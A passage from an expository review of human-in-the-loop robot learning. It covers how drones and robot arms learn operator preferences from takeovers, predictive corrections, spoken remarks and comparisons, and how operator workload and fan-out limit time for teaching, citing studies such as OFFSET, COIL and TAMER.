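Zhang and colleagues therefore train the robot to predict the whole range of results an action could have, not only the average, and to prefer actions whose worse results are least bad. This makes learning less sensitive to erratic timing, but doesn't reveal exactly when the operator became dissatisfied.

### When the operator does nothing

The system also learns something when the operator does not take over. In the last column of the table, this lowers the probability that the operator is cautious from 0.33 to 0.19. Bıyık calls not intervening implicit positive feedback, provided the person is present and able to intervene.

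Operators with other duties often don't meet that condition. The busier they are, the less the system can learn from their inaction and the more it can learn from a takeover. Suppose the operator is on the radio, and taking over requires three times as much effort (c = 3). Even with w = 0.8, the chance of a takeover falls from 58% to 4%. If the operator does nothing, all three weights remain about equally likely, while a takeover would raise the probability of w = 0.8 to 0.96.

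The system has no information about how busy the operator is, so it can wrongly infer that a busy operator prefers speed. If it assumes c = 1 and observes five missions without a takeover, it will put the probability of w = 0.8 at about 1%. Yet a cautious operator with c = 3 would let all five missions run without a takeover 83% of the time.

An operator can also fail to intervene because they wrongly predict what the system will do. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people accurately know what the robot is about to do, but acknowledge that this may not hold. An operator who expects the drone to turn into the valley has no reason to intervene until it misses the turn. Korkmaz and Bıyık also note that some people wait to intervene until the robot fails in a way they can still recover from. Expert Intervention Learning would count all but the last few states before such a late takeover as good.

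A designer could reduce these errors by counting silence only when separate evidence, such as gaze towards the relevant display, shows that the operator was watching. Even then, silence means only that the behaviour was not bad enough to be worth correcting, and the operator might have chosen something else.

### Predictive Preference Learning

A robot normally learns from a takeover about the place where it happened, which may not be where the danger was. If the operator turns a drone away before it reaches dangerous open ground, the drone gathers no experience of what to do there. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) addresses this by applying each correction to situations the robot would have reached if the operator had not stepped in.

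The method first shows the operator a forecast. In the driving version, the software predicts the car's path over the next ten steps, or one second, if it keeps repeating its current action. It draws this path on the screen as dots, red if the path leads to a collision and green if it looks safe. The operator can then take over before a collision, without having to guess what the car will do.

Suppose the operator brakes when the car would have continued. For the current state, the software records a preference for braking over continuing. It then records the same preference for each of the next L states on the forecast path, where L is called the preference horizon. With L = 4, every time step under operator control produces five comparisons.

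The software then adjusts the policy to fit the comparisons. For each one, the loss is

−log σ(β × [log π(correction) − log π(rejected action)])

where π is the probability that the policy gives an action in that state, σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and β is 0.1. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with the logarithm of the policy's probability in place of a reward. If the policy gives braking a probability of 0.2 and continuing 0.6, the loss is 0.75. Swapping the two probabilities reduces it to 0.64. A further term trains the policy to copy the operator's actions in the states where the operator really was in control.

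The copied judgements are guesses, since nobody observed what the operator would have done in the forecast states. If a drone is about to hit a mast, turning left is probably still right 0.3 seconds later. Three seconds later the drone would be past the mast, and turning left might send it into the trees. Cai and colleagues prove a bound that expresses this trade-off:

performance gap = O(√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist)

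The gap is the difference in expected reward between the operator's policy and the robot's. The O means that the gap is at most a constant multiple of the expression in brackets, under some technical assumptions. The three error terms are:

- ε is the error left over from training the policy imperfectly.
- δ_pref measures how far the copied comparisons differ from the ones the operator would really have produced in those states. It grows as L gets longer.
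- δ_dist measures how far the states in the comparison data differ from those the robot visits on its own. It shrinks as L gets longer, because the data then cover more of the path ahead.

If L is too short, the robot has no guidance in the states it is heading for, and if L is too long, it learns the wrong response to them. The bound doesn't give the best value of L, so the team found it by experiment. In driving it was 4, or 0.4 seconds.

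Five university students tested the method in a driving simulator. Each method had 10,000 steps of training, and the trained car then drove alone on new routes.

| Method | Steps under human control | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive Preference Learning | 29% | 76% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 49% | 46% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 52% | 23% |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 69% | 1% |

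Proxy Value Propagation, an earlier method, learns to avoid actions likely to cause a takeover. Intervention Weighted Regression copies the person and gives extra weight to takeovers. The human drivers succeeded 95% of the time. Training with Predictive Preference Learning took 12 minutes.

Most of the improvement seems to come from the copied comparisons. When a trained neural network acted as the operator, the full method succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 42% when the car only imitated the operator's actions and 4% when it used the comparisons without imitating actions. The method also doesn't need a perfect forecast. Success fell only from 81% to 78% with a simple formula that treated all other traffic as stationary.

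The human evidence is thin. All five students had driving licences and video game experience, and they practised until they had completed ten successful runs in a row. Cai and colleagues say the display reduces the mental burden of supervision, but they measured effort by how often people took control, not with a workload questionnaire. Watching a forecast that changes every second could be tiring. Cai and colleagues also did not test a physical robot, and they assume that the operator always knows and performs the best correction.

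### Combining policy updates with a reward model

A system can also learn a reward function from a correction, so that the correction has an effect beyond the moment of the takeover. *Deployable Vision-driven UAV River Navigation via Human-in-the-loop Preference Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for a drone that follows a river by camera. Its method, statewise hybrid preference alignment, uses each takeover twice.

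When the operator intervenes, the system directly makes the operator's action more probable at that step and the drone's proposal less probable. This update is precise but local. The system also trains a reward model to score the operator's action higher. The reward model then scores the steps where nobody intervened, and the policy shifts towards actions that led to higher scores. These scores may be wrong, so a limit on how far each update can move the policy keeps an inaccurate reward model from changing it too much.

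An overseer supervised five simulated flights, with 144 takeovers in 846 steps (17%). Every method used the same training data. The hybrid had the highest average reward and varied least across five starting positions. Direct updates alone came second, and the reward model alone hardly improved on the original policy. Training used the same starting positions, so the results are weak evidence that the drone would do well elsewhere.

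The drone then flew 1.7 km along the Wabash River in Indiana over five battery charges, retraining every 10 steps if there had been new takeovers. The overseer intervened in 23% of steps, and less often in the second half of the journey. Early on, the software that identified water in the camera image made mistakes beyond a bridge, and the drone turned back and forth until the overseer stepped in. By the last flight, it passed the highway without help despite a similar mistake. Wang and colleagues didn't test a competing method on the river, so some of the decline in interventions may reflect easier stretches.

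Predictive Preference Learning needs a forecast of where the robot is going but no reward model. The hybrid instead depends on a reward model trained on a few dozen corrections per flight. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same task.

### Explaining a correction in words

Both methods learn which action the operator preferred, but not why. When the operator turns the drone into the valley, exposure falls by 2, time rises by 2 and the drone crosses one more village. A standard method for learning from physical corrections changes every weight in proportion to these differences. It raises the penalty for exposure and lowers the penalties for time and crossing villages, although the operator may not have thought about villages.

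Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, let people speak while they correct the robot. One language model identifies which features the words refer to. Another estimates how far each weight should move and how confident it is. The software combines the words with the physical correction, feature by feature:

change in penalty = (u × d + m) / (k × u + 1)

Here d is how much the correction reduced that cost, m is the change the words suggest, u is the uncertainty about the words, and k is how strongly the system keeps a feature's weight near its old value. The system sets k low for features the person mentioned and high for the rest.

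Suppose the operator says "stay out of sight" while turning the drone. For exposure, let d = 2, m = 1 and k = 1. If the words are clear (u = 0.1), the penalty rises by 1.09, close to the 1 suggested by the words. If they are vague (u = 10), it rises by 1.91, close to the 2 suggested by the physical correction. For time, which the operator didn't mention, let d = −2, m = 0, k = 100 and u = 10. The penalty then falls by only 0.02.

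Abi Nader and colleagues tested combining speech and steering on 15 people with a steering wheel and a simulated car. The combination produced more accurate reward weights than either alone, and participants preferred it overall. They also found it easier to understand than steering alone, but not significantly easier to use. In simulations, words alone had worked almost as well as words with physical corrections, but real people were less exact. Some said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't correspond to any feature in the reward function, and one said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle.

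In a separate test with a robot arm, recording and interpreting each remark took roughly 3 to 6 seconds. That delay is acceptable for adjusting later behaviour but too long for avoiding an immediate hazard, which the operator must do by steering.

### Steering a robot that doesn't learn

A takeover can be useful even if the system learns nothing from it. In *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), people used a joystick to steer a robot arm whose policy was trained on large datasets of images, instructions and robot actions. The policy stayed the same throughout. Whenever the person moved the joystick, the software combined their command with the policy's in one of three ways. Full takeover ignored the policy's command, equal blending averaged the two, and agreement-based blending gave the policy more influence when both commands pointed in a similar direction.

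Fourteen people tried all three modes and full manual control without being told which was active. Thirteen of them completed the tests on a physical robot:

| Mode | Success rate | Time under human control | NASA-TLX (out of 100) | First-place votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot alone | 8.3% | 0% | – | – |
| Manual control | 34.5% | 100% | 53.8 | 0 |
| Agreement-based blending | 67.2% | 43% | 41.2 | 3 |
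| Equal blending | 64.3% | 45% | 38.5 | 4 |
| Full takeover | 77.4% | 44% | 36.2 | 6 |

People had to intervene less than half of the time, but that is still a lot for an operator with other work. In simulation, the share of time they intervened ranged from 32% with full takeover to 47% with equal blending. Experienced users had to intervene less, between 11% and 30% of the time on a set of simulated tasks.

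Zhou and colleagues conclude that performance doesn't capture what users prefer. Their main evidence comes from one user with quadriplegia who was very experienced at controlling robots. On the physical robot, he completed tasks 15.5% faster with the shared modes and succeeded equally often, yet he ranked manual control first and found it less demanding. He also ranked it first in simulation, even though two of the shared modes had lower workload scores. The researchers suggest that his skill and his lack of practice with the shared modes may explain his preference.

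The results from the larger group support the conclusion less strongly. The most successful mode received the most first-place votes both in simulation and on the physical robot. Still, seven of the 13 people who used the physical robot preferred a different mode, so choosing the mode that was best on average would have disappointed them.

Learning is also harder when the operator likes manual control. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's formula, c would be negative for someone who enjoys steering, and that person would often take over even when the robot was doing well. A system that treats every takeover as a complaint would keep changing behaviour the operator didn't object to.

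### Correcting an error or expressing a taste

If the drone is about to hit a power line, any operator would turn it away. If it is about to cross open ground, an operator with w = 0.8 would turn it away, but one with w = 0.2 would not. The log may record the same joystick movement whether the operator is correcting an error, as with the power line, or expressing a preference, as with the open ground.

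The system should apply the lesson about power lines for every operator, but use the estimate of w only for the person who made the correction. If it mistakes a preference for an error, one cautious operator will slow the drone down for everyone. If it makes the opposite mistake, each new operator will have to teach it about power lines again.

Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections were often worse than both the best available action and the demonstrations people gave. But some corrections that looked poor may have belonged to a different, equally workable strategy, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot had learned to grasp it from the right. Copying such corrections strictly could leave the robot switching between strategies. The team instead gives the robot a bonus during training for trying the operator's actions, and the bonus matters less as takeovers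 become rarer. It doesn't count towards the value of the moments before a takeover, because the robot could otherwise learn to get stuck to earn it. The method speeds up learning when corrections are imperfect, but it favours whatever completes the task and may discard an operator's harmless preference for grasping from the left.

The experiments above mostly tested error correction. Cai and colleagues told participants to put safety first and their personal driving preferences second, and measured whether the car reached its destination. In Wang and colleagues' study, the overseer stepped in only when the drone was unsafe or clearly inefficient. Abi Nader and colleagues showed participants the behaviour to teach. None of these studies measured whether two people with different preferences would end up with suitably different robots.

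Comparing operators can help separate the drone's errors from the operators' preferences. If nearly everyone turns away from the same mast, the drone is probably making an error, but if half of them turn into the valley, the choice is probably a matter of taste. With only one operator, the system may have to ask, perhaps after the flight, whether the operator would have taken the fast route if the map's exposure estimate had been correct. A "yes" suggests that the map is wrong, and a "no" suggests that w is wrong. If the map is wrong because it omits a gun position, for example, the system should correct the exposure cost and leave w alone.

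## How much attention can an operator spare for teaching?

Answering a question after a flight takes a little of the operator's time, but answering one during the flight also takes attention away from the drone, the radio and any other vehicles. How much attention is left depends on how busy the operator already is, which is hard to measure, and on how many machines the operator supervises.

### Measuring workload

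People usually fill in the NASA-TLX after a task. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that this makes it unsuitable for a system that has to adapt during the task. A single score for the whole mission can also hide a short period of overload, since an hour that includes five overloaded minutes may get the same score as an hour of steady work.

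Researchers can instead ask for ratings during the task. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) did this in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* with two people who commanded large groups of drones and ground robots. About every ten minutes, an experimenter named a type of workload and the commander rated it from 1 to 7. On one of the hardest days, the only rating due at a moment of high workload was missed because of a distraction. Ratings like these are most likely to be missed when workload is high, which is when they are most needed.

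A secondary task measures how much capacity a person has left over from the main task. *Plan or not* (2014) gave people puzzles to solve while they directed a search-and-rescue robot, and scored both the time they spent on the puzzles and their accuracy. It deducted half a question's points for each wrong answer to discourage guessing. However, the puzzles themselves add work, and a person who neglects them may be overloaded or just uninterested. The method is also unsuitable for soldiers on real missions.

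The operator doesn't have to do anything extra to provide physiological signals. Adams and colleagues recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. Neural networks used 30-second stretches of this data to estimate mental, physical, speech and listening workload separately. The software combined these estimates into a score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counted as overload.

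But the body reacts to things other than workload. At the start of one tense shift, a commander rated physical workload near the bottom of the scale, while the estimate from the sensors was above 60. Adams and colleagues attribute the difference to stress. They couldn't measure visual workload because the commander's virtual reality headset left no room for an eye tracker. Instead, they used a value from a model of a person supervising a single aircraft. The noise meter failed during every shift.

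### How many robots can one person supervise?

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can manage at once. It depends on two quantities, which *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Mulitple UAVs* (2014) defines for robots that work independently. Neglect time is how long the operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring the performance back up. The usual formula is

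fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a drone can fly for 90 seconds without attention and then needs 10 seconds of it, the operator can attend to nine others while it flies alone. The fan-out, or the number of drones one operator can handle, is therefore 10, and each drone takes up 10% of the operator's time. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this share the robot attention demand. In *Plan or not*, the fan-out was 1.66 with a basic robot and 2.30 with one that could plan for itself, so the demand fell from about 60% of the operator's time to 43%.

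Teaching adds to the interaction time:

| Teaching | Average interaction time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 s | 10 |
| A 10-second comparison at every fifth interaction | 12 s | 8.5 |
| A 5-second answer at every interaction | 15 s | 7 |
| A 10-second comparison at every interaction | 20 s | 5.5 |

An operator who answers a 10-second question at every interaction can therefore manage only about half as many drones. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, observe that robots with more autonomy leave their operators free time, and that the trend is to fill this time with more robots. Teaching takes up the same free time, so an organisation that assigns each operator as many drones as the formula allows leaves no time for teaching.

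Even without teaching, the formula is optimistic, because ten of these drones would keep the operator busy 100% of the time and would have to take turns perfectly. If they need attention at random, two or more will need it at the same moment 26% of the time. With five drones, this falls to 8%. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) has the same limitation in its estimate of the load on one person correcting ten learning robots. The estimated average load was only 8.5% to 30.8%, depending on the task, but the estimate came from data on a single robot and doesn't limit how many robots might need help at once.

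Fan-out also depends on the operator's opinion of the robots. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, split neglect time into how long a robot can really work alone and how long the person thinks it can. In their experiment, this model was more accurate than the two most common fan-out models, both of which overestimated the number of robots people could manage. If the operator in the example checks each drone after 40 seconds because 90 seems too risky, the fan-out is 5, even if the drones could work alone for longer.

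The number of robots one operator can handle depends on the task. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood used a similar equation that divides a robot's activity time by its interaction time. Their simulated search task reached a plateau at about 8 robots, but other tasks had no plateau, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). *FleetScape* (2026) applied the equation to drones that inspect structures. Each drone needed the pilot about once every 263 seconds, to launch it after charging, change its route, or fly it by hand after a collision warning or loss of GPS. The designers chose to test fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones.

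### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The US defence research agency DARPA tested much larger groups in its OFFSET programme, which ran exercises at military training sites built to look like towns. Adams and colleagues collected their workload data at the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The commander saw a model of the town in a virtual reality headset and sent vehicles to search buildings, find simulated enemies and secure a target. In one shift, a single commander deployed 103 different vehicles, some of them simulated.

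That is possible because the commander rarely deals with vehicles one at a time. A command such as "survey this building" applies to a group, and the software chooses suitable vehicles and plans their routes. Adams told Oregon State University that the commander selects a play and makes small adjustments, like a quarterback in American football. The fan-out formula assumes every robot needs its own interaction, so it doesn't apply to a group that responds to one command.

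The sensors produced 12,181 usable workload estimates, one every five seconds. About 3% of them (377) counted as overload, and none as underload. The overload was concentrated in certain periods. During one shift, 16% of the estimates were in the overload range while visitors watched and the team tried to keep every vehicle moving, compared with 5% in the rest of the shift. The longest continuous overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds. The number of vehicles was evidently not what made that period hard, because the team had already switched to only 30 simulated vehicles. The communications network kept failing, and the commander was struggling to issue commands.

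Both commanders said choosing individual vehicles by hand was a major burden. In one case, the software would assign real and simulated drones to the same task, and a commander had to pick out only the simulated ones because a mistake could have endangered people in the launch area. The commander described feeling "red lined". A rule such as "use only simulated drones today" would have removed this work, but software that tried to infer the rule from the commander's choices would have needed many of them first.

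They also found it disruptive when a teammate spoke to them, especially one who kept switching between asking for information and giving new tasks. They had to shift their attention from the virtual scene, work out what the person wanted and then return to the scene. A question from a learning system would presumably disrupt them in a similar way.

These results are encouraging for supervision, but we can infer little from them about spare capacity for teaching, because the swarm wasn't learning anyone's preferences. Both commanders had also helped to develop the system, had worked on the project for four years and used the interface for 3 to 8 hours a week. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety and ran the software that passed on commands. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), from another OFFSET team, describes five human roles, including separate people to plan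 the mission, operate the swarm and monitor its health. The commanders rated their own workload at 33 out of 100 on average, while the sensor estimates averaged 47, so a system that waited for an operator to report being busy might wait too long.

### Drone wingmen

The US Air Force faces this problem with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that an F-22 pilot first directed one of these drones in flight in early October 2026. The pilot gave high-level tactical instructions to a single YFQ-44A, and the drone's software carried out the manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The division of labour is the same as in OFFSET, but the pilot also has to fly a fighter.

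The Air Force hasn't made clear how many drones it expects one person to manage. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, notes that past proposals ranged from three to eight per crewed fighter. Suppose that flying and fighting leave the pilot 20% of the time for drones, and that each interaction takes 10 seconds. The pilot could then attend to each drone every 150 seconds with three drones, or every 400 seconds with eight. Adding a 5-second question to each interaction would lengthen these intervals to 225 and 600 seconds. The time figures are invented, but they show why we can learn little about managing eight drones from a test with one.

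On 1 December 2026, Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, warned that "we risk drowning people in the data" once all the sensors and aircraft are connected. He said that operators already faced an overwhelming cognitive load, and that choosing where to point and what to shoot would have to become largely intuitive. This was his professional judgement, and he cited no workload measurements. Still, adding questions about preferences to a cockpit that already presents too much information would be hard to justify. The first of these drones should enter service around the end of the decade, so the Air Force has time to learn pilots' preferences in simulators instead.

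### When should the system ask?

Asking an operator questions during a task interrupts the work, but asking afterwards relies on the operator's memory. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two with 18 people who tidied household objects while wearing smart glasses. A robot learned who owned each object and where it belonged. It asked questions during the tidying in one round and afterwards in another. In a third round it asked nothing, and people decided what to teach it.

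| Rating (1–7, higher is worse) | Questions during the task | Questions afterwards | No questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload (NASA-TLX) | 3.09 | 3.01 | 3.13 |
| Effort of working out what the robot still needed to know | 2.72 | 2.87 | 4.67 |
| Need to recall what they had been doing | 3.56 | 5.33 | 3.94 |
| Interruption | 3.20 | 2.28 | 2.52 |

NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly, even though the type of effort changed a great deal. The difference in interruption is less certain because the test across all three conditions was not significant. Eleven people gave their top ranking to questions asked during the task. But they were tidying at their own pace and lost nothing by stopping to talk. An operator with a drone approaching a power line would probably rate the interruption as much worse.

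A system could wait for a quiet moment. Adams and colleagues report that, in an earlier laboratory study, software used the same workload estimates to adjust how much a machine did for its operator, which improved performance. However, estimates based on 30 seconds of data will lag behind a sudden emergency. The operator also may not have time to spare as soon as a drone leaves the group. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second videos of drone swarms and asked which colour of drone had disappeared. After a small reduction in swarm size, people tended to report at least as much workload as when the size stayed the same. The effect was modest and vanished after large reductions, and watching short videos is very different from commanding a mission.

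The system also has to decide whether it needs help. With ThriftyDAgger (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), a robot can request a takeover when a situation is novel or risky. A situation counts as novel when several networks trained on the same demonstrations disagree about what to do, and as risky when the estimated chance of completing the task is too low. The designer chooses how often the robot may ask, and the software adjusts its thresholds to stay close to that rate. A drone using this method might ask for help in its first thick fog, or in a familiar gap between buildings where it has often failed.

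Neither test detects an unknown preference. A drone may have crossed the same open ground many times without difficulty and still have no data on whether this operator minds. To decide whether to ask about a preference, the system needs to estimate how much the answer would improve its choice. Suppose w is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Both of the drone's routes then have an expected reward of −2. If the drone asks the operator to choose and follows the answer, the expected reward rises by about 0.21, to −1.79, allowing for mistakes. The drone should therefore ask only if the penalty for interrupting is less than 0.21. If the operator is busy and the penalty is 0.5, it should pick a route without asking.

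If fog cuts the fast route's exposure cost to 1, the fast route is better for all three weights, so the question is worth nothing on this mission. But if the operator will face the original choice five times, the first answer is worth about 1.07 in total, and a system that considers only the current choice will ask too little.

### Choosing the kind of help

Some kinds of help take less effort from the operator than others. In *REALM* (Hagenow and Shah, 2025), a robot chooses among four options: no help, a choice between two paths, a correction in one direction, and full remote control. The software generates 50 possible continuations of the robot's movement, estimates how much uncertainty each kind of help would leave, and picks the one that removes the most uncertainty after a penalty for the effort it requires. Pressing a button is enough when the continuations fall into two clear groups,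 but the person has to steer when they spread in every direction.

Ten people used the system to help a robot arm that couldn't see the position of a part or the colour of the bin it belonged in. They finished faster and gave less input than with a version that always asked for full remote control, and seven of the ten preferred the system. Their workload scores on the NASA-TLX did not differ significantly between the two. With ten people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it doesn't show that workload stayed the same when people gave less input.

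REALM asks the operator for help when the robot's possible movements vary, such as at a junction with two paths. The question is unnecessary if both paths would suit the operator equally well. REALM also doesn't learn from the answers, so it would ask again at the next identical junction.

### COIL

*Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents COIL (Cost-Optimal Interactive Learning), a system that takes later tasks into account. COIL receives a list of upcoming tasks, such as objects to sort into bins. For each task, the robot can use a skill it already has, ask the person to teach it a new one, or ask the person to do the task. It can also ask how the person wants the task done, for example which bin to use. Each action has a cost, and COIL looks for the plan with the lowest total cost.

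The method treats this as a standard facility location problem, in which a company decides where to open warehouses. Opening a warehouse costs money, but it can then serve several customers cheaply. Here the customers are tasks, and teaching a skill is like opening a warehouse because the skill can be used for every similar task that follows, while asking the person to do a task takes care of only that task.

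In most of the simulations, a task cost 80 if the person did it and 10 if the robot did. A question about preferences cost 20, and teaching a skill cost 50, 100 or 200. Suppose teaching costs 100 and the list contains five mugs and one plate:

- If the person does everything, the cost is 6 × 80 = 480.
- If the robot learns to handle both objects, the cost is 2 × (100 + 20) + 6 × 10 = 300.
- If the robot learns only to handle mugs, the cost is 100 + 20 + 5 × 10 + 80 = 250.

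COIL would therefore learn about mugs and leave the plate to the person. It wouldn't ask where the plate goes, since the robot will never move it. Before each task, COIL works out how its plan would change for each possible answer about the person's preference. It asks only if the expected saving exceeds the cost of asking.

Finding the optimal plan can take a very long time, so COIL uses an approximation that was close to optimal in tests. It replans after every step. If the robot fails to learn a skill the person tries to teach, COIL lowers its estimate of the chance that teaching will work and may give the person the tasks that need that skill.

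Vats and colleagues tested COIL in two simulations and on a real robot arm beside a conveyor belt. The table compares its total cost with that of the best competing method in each case:

| Test | Cost of teaching | COIL | Best competitor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated grid, 15 objects | 50 | 631 | 631 | 0% |
| Simulated grid, 15 objects | 100 | 840 | 893 | 6% |
| Simulated grid, 15 objects | 200 | 1,158 | 1,200 | 3% (not significant) |
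| Simulated arm, 30 objects | 50 | 1,519 | 1,705 | 11% |
| Simulated arm, 30 objects | 100 | 1,722 | 1,990 | 13% |
| Simulated arm, 30 objects | 200 | 2,099 | 2,528 | 17% |
| Real conveyor, 20 objects | 100 | 870 | 1,075 | 19% |

Much of COIL's advantage with the simulated arm came from learning when to stop requesting lessons. The mugs were too wide for the gripper, and a version of COIL that didn't learn from failed teaching had a 7% to 19% higher cost than the full version. The conveyor result is an average of four runs. In a fifth, the robot couldn't learn to handle a shiny white mug, and COIL left 19 of the 20 objects to the person, while the competing method kept requesting lessons.

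On the conveyor, COIL asked about preferences 1.5 times per run on average, against 14 for its competitor. But the person had to handle more objects with COIL, 12.25 against 9.75. When the penalty for teaching in the simulated grid was 200, the person did 13 of the 15 tasks. A plan can minimise the person's total burden by having the robot do very little, which would defeat the purpose of giving an operator several drones.

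Vats and colleagues chose the costs themselves instead of measuring them on people. Each cost was constant during a run, so a question had a cost of 20 whether the person was idle or overwhelmed. For an operator, COIL would need costs that rise and fall with workload. It would also need the tasks specified in advance, which is realistic for a planned series of inspections but not for a search in which each discovery changes the plan. COIL also assumes that preferences don't change.

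### Does teaching pay for itself?

One reply to all these demands on the operator is that teaching reduces later work. In COIL's cost model, if teaching costs 100 and a preference question costs 20, letting the robot learn has a lower total cost than doing the work by hand from the second similar task onwards. If teaching costs 200, it takes four tasks. It also took four on the conveyor, where the person's own work cost only 50 per object.

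Teaching saves less time when the operator already has a capable drone. Suppose six comparisons take 60 seconds in total and shorten each later interaction from 10 seconds to 8. The operator needs 30 interactions to recover the time. At roughly one interaction every 100 seconds, that takes about 50 minutes, but the OFFSET drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery. If the same answers apply to five drones, the operator recovers the time in about 10 minutes. Teaching is therefore much more likely to save time overall within a mission when the system applies one operator's answers to the whole group.

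Several other conditions would have to hold. The system must learn the preference correctly, and the preference must still apply when the situation changes. The operator needs a quiet period early enough in the mission to answer questions, because a minute of attention matters more during an emergency than on the way home. The operator must also check the drones less often once they have learned, or their better behaviour will save little attention. Perkins and colleagues draw this distinction between what a robot can do and what a person thinks it can do.

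An organisation can avoid most of these conditions by moving the teaching outside the mission, as Meng and colleagues did with their questionnaire for off-road drivers. The OFFSET commanders used mission plans that the team had prepared in advance, and one commander described running them as fairly low workload. But the same commander complained that there was no real way to change a plan once new threats appeared. Operators would also need a quick way to correct preferences learned beforehand, or they would again have to direct vehicles one by one.

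## How much usable feedback can an operator give?

In one minute, a person can compare one pair of videos, speak about 150 words, or give 120 readings by moving a mouse along a rating scale. These forms of feedback are not equally useful to a learning system. People make mistakes, react late, and raise their standards as a robot improves.

### Comparisons

Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, tested three ways of asking for preferences with 10 adults who had partial or complete paralysis. Participants watched videos of a robot fetching objects in a kitchen. The researchers wanted to know how fast participants wanted it to move, how often it should notify them, and how far away it should stay. Covering every pair of settings in every situation would have taken 153 comparisons. The researchers stopped each session after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue,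 and by then participants had completed about 41 comparisons, or one every 44 seconds.

The 44 seconds per comparison is more useful for planning than the 153 comparisons, because the method asked about every pair and a system that chooses its questions needs far fewer (Merker and colleagues asked ten per task). The time per comparison depends on the person and on the length of the videos. An operator without a motor impairment might answer faster, and Christiano and colleagues used clips only one or two seconds long.

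People also give wrong answers. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025), ten people who train such systems in their daily work compared clips of a simulated hopping robot. The instructions said to prefer whichever robot moved further to the right, so each question had a correct answer. Participants got 12.8% wrong. If errors are random, a choice between two options with that error rate carries at most 0.45 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a perfectly reliable one.

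The same people also tried an interface that let them compare groups of clips. In the same 21 minutes they produced 86.7% more preferences, and the error rate fell to 10.8%, but they found the work more mentally demanding. The count was higher partly because one judgement about two groups counts as several preferences. In simulations where software picked the groups and every method was limited to the same number of preferences, robots trained on group comparisons performed worse than robots trained on ordinary pairs.

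### Spoken and typed feedback

Shankar and colleagues also let participants describe in their own words what they liked and disliked. This took 6 minutes 16 seconds on average, including watching the task, and the answers ranged from 4 to 226 words. On every NASA-TLX scale, participants rated these descriptions as less of a burden than comparisons.

A questionnaire was faster still, at 4 minutes 10 seconds, though participants found free description less mentally and physically demanding. Free description scored slightly worse on effort and frustration, but only because one participant had just done the comparisons and was still exhausted.

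A language model then turns the words into rules. It first sorts each remark into categories that occupational therapists use, such as a person's physical abilities, values or surroundings. Next, it infers a default setting and any exceptions, each with a reason. For example, the robot might normally keep a medium distance but stay further away when it approaches from the side that makes the user uneasy. The model then converts these rules into yes-or-no decision trees. The software repeats the process ten times, and another language model picks the set of trees with the fewest structural faults. An operator can therefore use one remark to set several preferences and specify when each applies, while a comparison only ranks two options.

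The study doesn't show that descriptions are more accurate than comparisons or questionnaires. The researchers could not compare the resulting behaviour because participants had not finished the comparisons. Instead, two experts traced all 42 inferred preferences through to the decision trees and found no errors. Three occupational therapists judged the rules safe and faithful to what participants had said, and most participants agreed that the settings suited them. These checks are good evidence that the software translated the remarks correctly, but weaker evidence that people would like the behaviour, because the robot never carried out the new rules.

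### From TAMER to COACH

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method for learning from live ratings in which a trainer presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. The software learns to predict the rating each action would receive, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It does not learn when the trainer presses neither key, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

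A rating arrives after the action it refers to, so TAMER spreads it across recent actions. In one test, a simulated car chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, and TAMER divided each rating among the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and by the third game it cleared 66 lines on average. Other methods of the time learned much more slowly, although some eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve its play further. *Deep TAMER* (2017) used a neural network to extend the method to more complex inputs. In 15 minutes, its trainers produced agents that played the Atari game Bowling successfully, and most of these agents played better than their trainers.

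*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports a weakness in how TAMER learns. If a trainer praises a robot many times in quick succession for stopping near a ball, and later praises it only once for the same thing, TAMER lowers its predicted rating for stopping because the single reward is smaller than it predicted. In a test, the robot responded to this praise by driving away.

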